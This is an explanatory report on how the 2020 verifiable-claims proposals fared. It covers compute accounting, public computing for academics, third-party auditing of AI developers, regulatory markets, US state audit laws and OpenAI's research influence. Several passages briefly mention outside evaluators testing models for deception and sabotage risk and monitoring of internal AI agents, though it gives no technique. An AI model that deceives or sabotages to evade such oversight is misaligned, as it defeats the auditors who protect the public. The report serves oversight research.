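It matters most for international agreements, where a government might well want to cheat. In an appendix on arms control, Brundage and colleagues suggested that inspectors might find chips easier to track than software, but stressed that they had no ready solution. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, worked out a possible method. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors could then check whether the copies matched the record, and monitoring chip sales would make it harder to build a secret data centre.

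A 2025 study by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, including Brundage, who also worked on the 2020 report, proposed combining security features in chips with separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers, so that verifying an agreement wouldn't depend on any one of them. They cautioned that much of the technology had yet to be built or fully tested. Nvidia and Apple had a commercial reason to build secure hardware, since customers wanted to keep their data private.

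### Measuring compute

Two companies can mean different things by the same number of operations, because an operation on 8-bit numbers needs much less hardware than one on 64-bit numbers, and because a company may or may not count failed experiments or the training of an earlier model it reused. Brundage and colleagues recommended that at least one AI laboratory account for all the compute in a single project, as precisely as it could, and report whether others could do the same. An auditor might then notice that a company had far more computing power than its declared projects needed, and ask what it was doing with the rest.

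OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, published a month after the verifiable-claims report, gave the training compute for every size of the model, but its GPT-4 report in 2023 gave none, citing competition and safety. The fullest accounts have come from other organizations. In 2025 the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit, estimated the environmental impact of creating a series of language models. It found that development work, which most companies leave out, added about 50% to the impact of training.

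The EU now requires developers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open models, to document their training compute and give the figure to regulators on request, but not to publish it. The Commission accepts figures with errors of up to 30%, which are accurate enough for applying a compute threshold but far from the detailed accounting that the report proposed. The requirement has more to do with thresholds than with the report's proposal.

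### Computing for academics

Academics are well placed to check companies' claims because they usually have no financial interest in the answer, but few can afford to train or test a large model. Brundage and colleagues recommended that governments substantially increase funding for academic computing. Researchers could then build open alternatives to commercial models, look for hidden flaws in existing ones, and repeat experiments to check the results.

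In January 2021 an American law set up a task force to plan the National AI Research Resource, which would offer computing power, data and training. Two years later the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. The programme opened in January 2024 as a much smaller pilot, with contributions from 25 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The verifiable-claims report had warned that industry donations were not a reliable long-term solution, because they depend on companies' fortunes. They are also awkward if researchers are supposed to check the donors' claims.

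Britain's programme includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that came fully into service in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Academics can do a lot of useful research on it, but they could not repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run, which used more than 100,000 chips, in a reasonable time.

More computing power would not fully solve the problem. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" assumed that companies would go on publishing most of their research, and that academics mainly lacked the computing power to repeat it. Companies now keep the weights, data and training methods of their best models secret, so academics don't know enough about the experiments to repeat them.

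The report was one of several calls for public computing. It cited an earlier proposal by John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, the university behind the American campaign. Governments also had broader aims than checking companies' claims, such as helping their own scientists and start-ups compete.

### What verification cannot do

Brundage and colleagues did not think that verifiable claims would be enough to make AI development responsible. Narrow claims are easier to verify than the broad ones the public cares more about. A company can show that its model passed a particular safety test much more easily than it can show that the model is safe. Companies can also choose which claims to make. For example, Twitter's bias bounty covered a tool the company had already studied and partly withdrawn. AlgorithmWatch complained that more important algorithms, such as those that choose which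 posts and advertisements people see, remained closed.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also recognised that people may never use the means they have to check developers' claims. Customers who say they care about privacy often choose the more convenient product. Exposing a false claim also changes little if the people it harms have no power over the company. For these reasons, the report argued that regulation would be necessary to make developers provide evidence and to limit some uses of AI.

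Some critics think that unequal power undermines the mechanisms themselves. Kucenko and colleagues describe a workshop on bias bounties with queer participants, who worried that they would have to expose themselves to abuse or reveal private information to prove that a system had harmed them. The workshop's organisers concluded that bounties could not work unless the affected communities owned them, since a company that runs its own bounty decides what counts as harm and whether to act on it. The 2020 report acknowledges a similar weakness in its own workshop, where fewer than a third of the participants were women, and people with low incomes or disabilities were under-represented.

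## Did independent auditing of AI companies follow?

Independent auditing of AI companies has begun, but it is much weaker than what Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and their co-authors had in mind in 2020. Government institutes and private groups test leading models, mostly by invitation and with limited access. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. No government has fully adopted Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's more ambitious plan, in which companies would have to buy regulation from licensed private firms.

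### The case for outside auditors

AI companies have good reasons to withhold some information, including commercial secrets, personal data and details that would help people misuse a system. But as Brundage and colleagues pointed out in the 2020 report, these reasons can encourage a company to avoid scrutiny. If a company publishes only its own assessment, outsiders can't easily tell whether the assessment is honest. A third-party auditor could see the confidential material under secure conditions and tell everyone else whether the company's claims were accurate. Auditors might check how well a system protects privacy, how the company tested it for safety, or where the training data came from.

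In their 2021 update, Avin and colleagues added that an auditor could release private information in anonymised or combined form. Cryptographic methods might let auditors verify some claims without seeing the sensitive data. They thought audits would build trust only if failing one had real consequences.

The 2020 report described four forms that auditing could take, and some of them now exist in part:

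- An independent body audits companies, with government power to punish them. No such body yet covers the leading AI models.
- Government agencies do all the auditing. The British and American AI institutes test models, but they have no general power to demand access.
- Private experts do it. This is the approach in Illinois.
- Companies audit themselves and publish some of the results. The safety reports that companies release with new models are close to this.

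The report left open whether the audited companies, the industry's largest firms or taxpayers should pay for audits. It suggested that auditors might want to protect their reputations, as accountants do. It also discussed licensing auditors, but said that one licence might not cover such varied technology.

Nobody had yet established how to audit an AI system, which helps explain why the report recommended only a task force to study the question. The task force would choose which kinds of AI to audit first, find ways to protect trade secrets and work out the funding.

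### Regulatory markets

The report mentioned one possible way to pay for audits, which came from two of its own authors. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, argued that governments were too slow and too short of money and expertise to regulate AI well. In 2017 Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. Self-regulation could draw on the companies' expertise, but it would not be accountable to the public. Clark and Hadfield wanted to attract private money and engineers to regulation without letting the industry set its own goals. Their plan works like this:

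1. The government decides what regulation must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and leaves the method open.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which can be businesses or nonprofits, if they show that their methods achieve the required results.
3. It requires every company in the field to buy oversight from one of them. A company can switch regulators but cannot go without one.
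4. Each private regulator writes its own rules and builds its own tools. It might use machine learning to spot dangerous behaviour in driving data, and it could fine its clients.
5. The government measures the results and suspends or revokes the licences of regulators that fall short.

An auditor checks whether a company has met a standard or told the truth, whereas a private regulator would also decide in detail what the company had to do. Clark and Hadfield suggested that OpenAI's safety and policy team could leave to become a business of this kind. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, kept the same basic plan.

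### Would private regulators compete to be lenient?

The main objection is that companies will choose the least demanding regulator. Clark and Hadfield recognised this danger and discussed credit rating agencies as a warning. Those agencies earn most of their money from the organisations whose debt they rate, and before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed.

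"Regulatory Markets for AI Safety" argued that licensed private regulators should compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because each would lose its licence if it missed the government's targets. Officials might have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and rival regulators would have a reason to expose cheating. The paper acknowledged that the system would still depend on the government's ability and willingness to act.

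An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose two regulators each have five clients that pay $2 million a year, so each earns $10 million. If one becomes lenient and attracts all ten clients, it earns $20 million, unless the government catches it and it earns nothing. Over a single year, leniency pays unless the chance of being caught is at least 50%:

$20 million × (1 − chance of being caught) > $10 million

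A regulator that expects to stay in business for many years has more to lose, so a smaller chance of being caught would deter it from poor oversight. But the government must still be able to recognise poor oversight. That is easier with car accidents, which are common enough to count, than with a catastrophe that has never happened.

*Both eyes open* (2023) modelled a regulatory market and found that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire, because companies adjust their behaviour to how closely regulators check them. It recommended paying regulators by default and withholding the money if they miss something they should have caught.

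Clark and Hadfield also warned that competition among regulators would be difficult if only two or three companies built a particular kind of AI. This is a serious problem for the most advanced models, because a regulator with only a handful of potential clients would be under strong pressure to keep each one.

### What the law requires

The EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included third-party auditors, but the final Act lets developers do their own assessments of most of the high-risk systems it lists.

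The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more of the companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed. They can also skip it if they search early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator, but they must then take the extra uncertainty into account. The code therefore makes outside testing of these models the default, but it does not require an audit of the whole company.

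American states have taken several approaches:

| Measure | Role of outsiders | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers disclose how far outsiders helped assess a model | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | No compulsory audit | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly audit of large developers | Starts in January 2027, audits in January 2028 |
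| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards and a public register for auditors | Signed in September 2026 |
| Virginia's HB 797 | A study of how to license auditors | Enacted in 2026 |

According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Illinois has added independent verification to the kind of disclosure that California and New York require. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits from 2026, but it was vetoed.

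The Illinois audit requirement applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the larger fine is less than 0.6% of any covered company's revenue, so damage to its reputation may matter more. Companies must publish redacted versions of the audit reports, according to Illinois Senate Democrats. The auditors check whether a company has complied with the Act, which is narrower than checking whether its models are safe.

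SB 813 is the closest of these laws to a regulatory market. It directs a state agency to set up a process for approving "independent verification organisations", which would assess AI systems. AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from offering AI audits. But an article posted by the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author, describes the system as voluntary. California is therefore organising a supply of private assessors but, unlike Illinois, not requiring companies to hire them. Neither state has combined these steps with Clark and Hadfield's idea of judging private regulators by their results.

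California's agency must first convene working groups to develop the standards, and Virginia has asked a commission to recommend legislation, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Both states are now doing much the same work that the 2020 report proposed for a task force.

New York City's experience shows how an audit law can fail. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit for bias. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law covered their tools, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it. The Illinois law avoids some of this problem because it covers a few well-known companies, and which of them need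 an audit depends on their revenue.

At the federal level, auditing still depends on promises. Under the September 2026 accord, an internal team and then an external auditor should check whether each company's safeguards work, Mascellino reported. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates. They must hire the auditors by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies also have until 31 January to set minimum internal standards for their safeguards, so an auditor could start a month before those standards are agreed.

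### What outsiders can see

The main government testers are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. Private groups include METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour such as deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government institutes found safety problems in some models before release, and that the developers then dealt with them.

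But their survey of practice at the end of 2025 found that most evaluators had only "black-box" access, meaning they could send requests to a model and read its answers. A few, particularly the government institutes, had also seen a model's written reasoning or internal company documents. Full "white-box" access, which lets an evaluator examine the model's weights and inner workings, was very rare. Evaluators usually tested a model once, although companies often changed their systems later.

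AI companies have considerable control over what the public learns from outside assessments. They usually give evaluators access under confidential contracts, and can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. Some safety reports mention outside testers without naming them or explaining their methods. An evaluator that publishes embarrassing results also risks losing future access.

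Independent auditing has shown signs of improvement. In 2025 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and his co-authors considered this one of the first real audits, though of the most basic kind. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators employee-level access, which would go well beyond the usual arrangement. The next month METR published an outside review of how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents.

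### AVERI's levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* came from a group led by AVERI, the nonprofit that Brundage launched in January 2026. According to The Decoder, it had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. The paper divides audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much an auditor can verify without trusting the company:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
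|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning and some internal information | Possible now |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | Also test logs, compute records, past incidents and staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | The inner workings of all models, and any other area of concern | Not yet feasible |
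| AAL-4 | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and management in enough depth to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

The two lower levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch a company that is lying. AAL-4 would be reliable enough to support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies.

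They also wanted audits to cover whole companies, because even a sound test of one model can miss other risks. An auditor might find that a public chatbot is well protected without learning about a riskier model that staff use internally. A company might add a new tool to a system after the test, or protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly.

This sets a higher standard than the 2020 report, which focused mostly on checking particular claims. Current practice falls short of both. The 2020 report called for auditors with privileged access, enough information and strong incentives to tell the truth, but most evaluators still lack at least the first two. The 2026 paper states that frontier AI auditing, as it defines the term, does not yet exist.

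### Who chooses the auditor?

The report's question about funding is still unsettled. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argued that safety claims still rely on companies' own evaluations or on "company-selected vendors". It proposed a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, so that they would depend less on the companies they assess.

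Brundage and colleagues called for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and research into other ways to pay auditors. They also proposed a body to supervise auditors, like the one the United States created for accountants after the Enron scandal, in which the auditor Arthur Andersen had approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Avani Desai also asked who audits the auditors in *Schellman CEO* (2026), an article about the White House accord. Her firm sells AI assurance, so it could benefit from stricter requirements for auditors.

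Independent auditors would still face technical difficulties. Brundage and colleagues warned that some findings could become misleading within days or weeks, and recommended automated monitoring between full audits. This monitoring would make auditing more useful but more expensive. Insurers and large customers might help pay for it indirectly by offering better terms to companies that pass.

### From the 2020 report to today's audits

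AVERI has the clearest connection to the 2020 report. Seven of that report's authors also worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*, including Brundage, Girish Sastry and Cullen O'Keefe, who were all at OpenAI in 2020. The newer paper keeps the central idea that independent experts should use confidential information to verify companies' claims. Elizabeth Barnes, another OpenAI author of the 2020 report, later founded METR. She had helped make the case for outside scrutiny before she began providing it, though she may have wanted to test models for dangerous abilities anyway.

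The link to the new laws is weaker. Illinois modelled its Act largely on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but neither of those laws requires audits. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. The bill resembles a regulatory market closely enough that Clark and Hadfield may well have influenced it, but their paper explained that governments had already used private inspectors for decades in fields such as medical devices. Legislators also had the familiar example of financial auditing, which the 2020 report had used.

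## How much of the influence can be credited to OpenAI?

OpenAI deserves most of the credit for "AI and Compute", the staged release of GPT-2 and the cooperation paper. It deserves less for the two large reports, which drew heavily on people at Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere. Researchers outside the company were already working on most of the same questions, so much of this work would probably have appeared without OpenAI, though some of it would have come later and received less attention. OpenAI mainly contributed a model worth experimenting on and a large audience. Its researchers also had a conflict of interest, and since 2024 some have left over limits on what they could publish.

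### Who wrote the five works

| Work | Authors at OpenAI | Who led it |
|---|---|---|
| *Malicious Use* report, 2018 | 3 of 26 | Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge |
| "AI and Compute", 2018 | 2 of 2 | OpenAI |
| Final report on the GPT-2 release, 2019 | 9 of 15 | OpenAI |
| Cooperation paper, 2019 | 3 of 3 | OpenAI |
| Verifiable-claims report, 2020 | 10 of 59 | Researchers at OpenAI, Cambridge and the Montreal institute Mila |

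*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* began as an Oxford and Cambridge project. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute organised the 2017 workshop with two Cambridge centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Of the 36 listed participants, only Dario Amodei and Jack Clark gave OpenAI as their affiliation, while three gave DeepMind. Eleven of the report's 26 authors worked at the Future of Humanity Institute or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The authors appear in order of contribution, with Clark third, Michael Page 23rd and Amodei last, which suggests that Clark did most of OpenAI's share of the work. When the report came out, OpenAI itself described almost a year of joint work with the Oxford institute, one of the Cambridge centres, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a Washington think tank, the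 Center for a New American Security, among others.

Credit for the verifiable-claims report is harder to divide. Its five lead authors contributed equally. Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger were at OpenAI, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield were at Cambridge, and Jasmine Wang was at Mila but had done part of the work at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues do not say which institution hosted the San Francisco workshop. Specialists drafted the sections on their own subjects, and the lead authors revised them. According to the title page, the other authors did not necessarily endorse everything in the report, so the author list does not show whose idea a particular mechanism was. Four authors worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Partnership on AI announced its staff's role, in *PAI Researchers Co-author Multistakeholder Report on Improving Verifiability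 in AI Development*.

Headcounts like these also depend on when people changed jobs. Brundage joined OpenAI within months of the first report, so he counts towards Oxford in 2018 and OpenAI in 2020, although he pursued many of the same questions throughout. Gillian Hadfield, whose background in law and economics shows throughout the cooperation paper, was both a professor at Toronto and an adviser to OpenAI.

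### What OpenAI could add

An academic could recommend a staged release, but trying one required an unreleased model. The GPT-2 report had six outside authors, including Sarah Kreps at Cornell and three researchers at the Middlebury Institute. Their experiments depended on OpenAI giving them models that were not yet public. This is the clearest case of work that needed a company, though not necessarily OpenAI. The academics who built Grover ran a similar release a few months later, following OpenAI's example.

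Inside knowledge mattered less. It probably made "AI and Compute" quicker to write and more accurate, but Sevilla and colleagues later found almost the same growth rate using mostly published information.

OpenAI also had unusual access to officials. Solaiman and colleagues mention discussions of GPT-2 with policymakers in defence and intelligence, and talks to Congress and the US Global Engagement Center, a government office that countered foreign propaganda. Officials had a reason to listen to people who had just built the technology. But the *Malicious Use* report attracted worldwide coverage even though only three of its authors were from OpenAI, so the universities could get attention too.

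### What others were already doing

In August 2018 Allan Dafoe, who led the AI governance group at Oxford, published a long research agenda on how to measure and forecast AI progress, how countries and companies might race one another, and what good institutions for governing AI would look like. It included much of what "AI and Compute" and the cooperation paper covered. Askell and colleagues referred readers to it for a broader overview of AI's effects on society. Their own contribution was to apply the economics of product safety to AI companies and to work out which changes would make cooperation easier.

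Outside auditing did not need OpenAI either. In February 2018, the same month as the *Malicious Use* report, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of three companies' software for identifying a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A follow-up study found that all three companies had since improved their software, reducing error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Buolamwini and Gebru ran their test without special access to the software's inner workings, though auditors with the confidential access that the 2020 report called for could check many more claims.

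Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed "model cards" that October. A model card is a short document describing what a model is for, how well it works for different groups of people, and where it should not be used. OpenAI published one with GPT-2 and named Mitchell's paper as the inspiration, so in this case the influence ran from Google's researchers to OpenAI. The company's later "system cards", the safety reports it publishes with new models, have a similar purpose and name.

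OpenAI's influence on the Partnership on AI is harder to judge. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership in 2016, and OpenAI joined the next year. According to Solaiman and colleagues, OpenAI helped with the Partnership's work on publication norms and co-hosted a discussion on the subject. Several members were already trying out the Partnership's ideas in 2019. Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon, for example, used a Partnership steering committee when they designed a deepfake detection competition. The Partnership would probably have worked on the misuse of AI anyway, but GPT-2 gave it an urgent example.

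CSET opened in January 2019 and soon had many more people working on AI and national security than OpenAI did. Saif Khan did his research on the chip supply chain at CSET.

These groups were not fully independent of one another. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, pledged $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, provided $55 million to start CSET, and funded the Oxford institute. Helen Toner was at Open Philanthropy when she co-wrote the 2018 report and at CSET when she co-wrote the 2020 one. So although several groups had similar ideas, some might not have thought of them alone. But the overlap also suggests that the ideas could have survived without OpenAI, because the same people had other employers willing to support the work.

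The *Malicious Use* report would almost certainly have appeared without OpenAI, and somebody would probably have written a similar paper on cooperation. A report on verifiable claims might have had fewer industry authors and covered computing hardware in less detail. An equivalent of "AI and Compute" could have taken longer to appear. Lennart Heim's 2021 study started as an update of OpenAI's trend, and he and Sevilla published their large study almost four years after "AI and Compute". The GPT-2 experiment is the hardest to imagine without OpenAI, since no other developer had announced that it was withholding a language model because of the risk of misuse.

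### Where the people went

The table lists what each person verifiably continued, because having once worked at the same place is not enough to show that someone took an idea to a new job.

| Person | Role in 2018–2020 | Later posts | What they continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | OpenAI's policy director | Co-founded Anthropic in 2021 | Asking governments to measure AI |
| Dario Amodei | Led much of OpenAI's research | Co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and runs it | Warning about races between companies |
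| Amanda Askell | OpenAI policy researcher | Anthropic, since 2021 | No specific proposal from the cooperation paper |
| Irene Solaiman | Led the report on the GPT-2 release | Hugging Face, since 2022 | Research on how to release models |
| Elizabeth Barnes | OpenAI researcher and co-author in 2020 | Founded the group that became METR | Outside scrutiny of AI developers |
| Jade Leung | Oxford researcher and co-author in 2020 | OpenAI, then Britain's AI Security Institute from 2023 | No specific proposal from OpenAI |
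| Helen Toner | Co-author in 2018 and 2020, at other institutions | OpenAI's board, 2021–2023 | No specific proposal from either report |

Clark clearly carried his proposal for government monitoring of AI from OpenAI to Anthropic. He had urged it on Congress in 2018, and in 2021, when he was at Anthropic, he and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge published a detailed plan for it. Two years later Anthropic asked Congress to give NIST, the agency he had suggested, more money to do the monitoring. That doesn't make Clark responsible for NIST's present role in testing AI models, since NIST was an obvious candidate.

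At Hugging Face, Solaiman continued to study how to release models, but treated staged release as one option among several and examined what could go wrong with it.

In 2022, Barnes founded a team at the Alignment Research Center to test whether models had dangerous abilities. Paul Christiano, who started the nonprofit, had also worked at OpenAI and attended the 2019 workshop. The team tested GPT-4 before its release and later became METR. METR's work now also influences OpenAI from outside. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations whose assessors would work inside the company.

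At Anthropic, Askell became best known for shaping the character and values of its models, which has little to do with cooperation between companies. Amodei's 2026 appeal to slow down repeats much of the reasoning in her paper, but he has talked about AI safety long enough that he could have reached it himself.

The careers of Leung and Toner show why OpenAI should not get credit for everyone who once had a connection with it. Leung had two relevant employers before she entered government. She helped build Oxford's AI governance group, then led governance work at OpenAI. She went on to become the British institute's chief technology officer and, in 2025, also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Toner already had a career in AI policy when she joined OpenAI's board, and she brought outside expertise into the company.

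The best evidence of a recommendation becoming company practice comes from Brundage, who recommended red teaming in both the 2018 and 2020 reports and stayed at OpenAI, where he had the authority to help put it into practice. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he credits the teams he led with starting OpenAI's external red-teaming programme and driving its first several system cards. Business Insider also credited him with introducing the external testing. His account of his own teams is naturally favourable, but it names specific programmes that OpenAI did set up.

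### Did the research serve the company?

Critics have accused OpenAI of regulatory capture, where an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, but their accusations are nearly opposite. When Sam Altman suggested to the US Senate in 2023 that the government should license powerful AI models, some said this would keep smaller competitors out. Others think the company wants as little regulation as it can get. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan that OpenAI's 2025 safety statement was part of a broader push to "minimize real government oversight". OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

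OpenAI's lobbying gives some support to Chaudhry's view. In 2022, according to Time magazine, the company told European officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required independent audits of the largest developers. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced AI instead of individual states. There are reasonable arguments for national rules, but in 2020 OpenAI's researchers had co-written a paper that argued for third-party audits. The paper did not commit the company to supporting a law that required them.

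The research of 2018–2020 was more than lobbying. Askell and colleagues argued that profit would not make AI companies careful enough, and Brundage and colleagues wanted outsiders to check the claims of OpenAI and other AI developers. A company that cared only about avoiding regulation would probably not have funded either paper. But neither paper placed an immediate burden on OpenAI. The 2020 report recommended a task force on auditing rather than an audit of OpenAI, and OpenAI promised only to look at adopting several of the mechanisms it proposed.

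"AI and Compute" fitted the company's interests more closely. It argued that larger training runs would bring better AI, which gave governments a reason to prepare and investors a reason to pay for OpenAI's computers. In 2019 the company said it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing. The independent studies that later confirmed the growth rate are therefore a better reason to trust it than OpenAI's good intentions. Nobody outside the company could repeat its search for misuse of GPT-2, so that work has no such check.

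Brundage had come to think he could do some policy research better outside OpenAI. When he left in October 2024, he said he wanted more freedom to publish, wanted to be less biased, and had done much of what he had set out to do there. So many people reviewed OpenAI's publications by then that he could not write about everything he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable for a company and had helped write OpenAI's own rules, but he said the limits had "become too much". He also thought the public was right to question policy ideas from people with a financial interest in them.

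His departure was friendly. He recommended OpenAI as a place to work, and Altman was among those who commented on drafts of his explanation for leaving. In it, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. OpenAI offered his next project money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, without asking to review what he published. He had not decided whether to accept, because even unconditional support could reduce his independence or appear to.

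Other former employees were more critical. In an interview with Fortune (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI and said the communications staff had growing influence over that research.

When Brundage left, OpenAI moved his economic researchers under its new chief economist. The next dispute was in that team, where Tom Cunningham resigned in September 2025 and told colleagues that the team was becoming the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace, and that Cunningham had gone to METR. Both articles were based on a Wired investigation. Kwon replied in an internal message that because OpenAI was putting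 AI into the world, it had to build solutions as well as point out problems.

In the spring of 2026 the New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had stopped or sidelined several studies. Saunders lists their subjects in *AI Politics 13*: AI's environmental effects, differences in ChatGPT use between men and women and between cities and the countryside, its influence on career choices, and long-term economic forecasts. Lehane told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics". That is a fair reason to drop work that is too speculative, as long-term forecasting arguably is, but a poor one for not counting who uses ChatGPT, which OpenAI can do better than anyone else.

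Saunders points out that companies also supply more of the evidence lawmakers hear. He cites a Stanford report that found industry's share of congressional witnesses had tripled to 37% in about a decade, while academics' share had fallen to 15%. A company that keeps unwelcome research private has more influence over policy when few other witnesses can provide the missing evidence.

The most serious dispute concerned safety testing. In early October 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A Chinese report, 机器之心's *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026), adds that OpenAI suspected them of giving confidential material to an outside safety evaluator without going through the approved process. The three responded with an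 open letter. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) links the case to the wider question of independent testing. A company has to protect secrets that could help an attacker or a competitor, but if it alone decides what evaluators may see, they cannot easily find out what it has withheld. The assessors OpenAI brought in in November 2026 work under published protocols on conflicts of interest, disputes and what they may publish.

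None of these complaints concerns the five works from 2018 to 2020, when OpenAI was much smaller and had no popular product to protect. The problem is not limited to OpenAI, either. Clark now leads the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside a company with the same kind of commercial interest. Saunders credits Anthropic with publishing unflattering results, such as a study in which engineers who used its coding tool understood their work less well. He also notes that Anthropic is selective about what it discloses, and that a reputation for candour is part of its brand.
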